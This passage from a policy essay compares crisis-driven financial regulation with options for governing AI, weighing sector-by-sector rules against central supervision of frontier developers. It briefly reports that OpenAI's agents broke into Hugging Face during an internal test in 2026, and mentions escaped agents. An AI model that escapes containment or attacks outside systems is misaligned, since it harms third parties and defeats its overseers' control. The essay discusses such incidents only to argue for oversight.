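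### Reform without a crash

Most of finance's protections came after disasters. The United States created the Federal Reserve in 1913, six years after a banking panic, and federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. International banking supervisors formed the Basel Committee in 1974, following the collapse of the German bank Herstatt. More reforms followed the 2008 crisis. Spain's reserves for future loan losses are an exception, though people there remembered an earlier Spanish banking crisis.

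The history therefore shows which tools regulators can use, but little about how to get governments to adopt them in time. People who expect AI to follow the same course would have detailed plans ready for use after a serious incident, when governments are willing to act. But rules written in a panic tend to address the last disaster. Europe's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, were about escaped agents rather than shared models. Waiting for a crash is also a poor way to deal with harm that can't be undone.

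### Governing AI sector by sector

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs exceptional treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to reorganise around them. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would give institutions time to adapt. They see races to cut corners on safety as an old problem that governments should deal with through rules for each sector. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can develop powerful AI, because restrictions would concentrate power and leave more people relying on the same few models.

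The history of self-driving cars gives some support to those who prefer industry regulators to a general AI regulator. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. A regulator that knew about cars could see the harm, identify the company and act. Finance supports their view too, since the most advanced work on interacting AI agents comes from central banks, which understand the markets. A general AI regulator might not know, for example, that traders rush to sell when they expect a trading halt.

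Other harms cross sectors. Suppose employers, banks and landlords all use AI to screen applicants, and each system wrongly rejects 2% of people. If the systems' mistakes are unrelated, about one person in 125,000 will be wrongly refused a job, a loan and a home. If all three rely on the same model and it wrongly rejects the same people each time, one person in 50 will be refused all three. The regulators of employment, banking and housing would each see a 2% error rate in both cases, so none would have a reason to worry.

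The break-ins of 2026 also pose a problem for a purely sectoral approach, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI, before anyone had put them to work in a regulated industry. As Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, laws on computer crime and negligence already apply to every company, and better security would have limited the damage. But those laws mostly apply after the harm, and they don't require anyone to check, before a developer switches on its agents, that it can contain them.

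Sector regulation and central supervision can work together. Sector regulators could remain responsible for how banks, hospitals and employers use AI, while a single body supervised frontier developers and recorded which models critical services in every sector depend on. Britain already designates critical suppliers to finance. Extending the list to suppliers of hospitals, energy and transport would not require a new theory of AI, but several ministries would have to agree to share their data.
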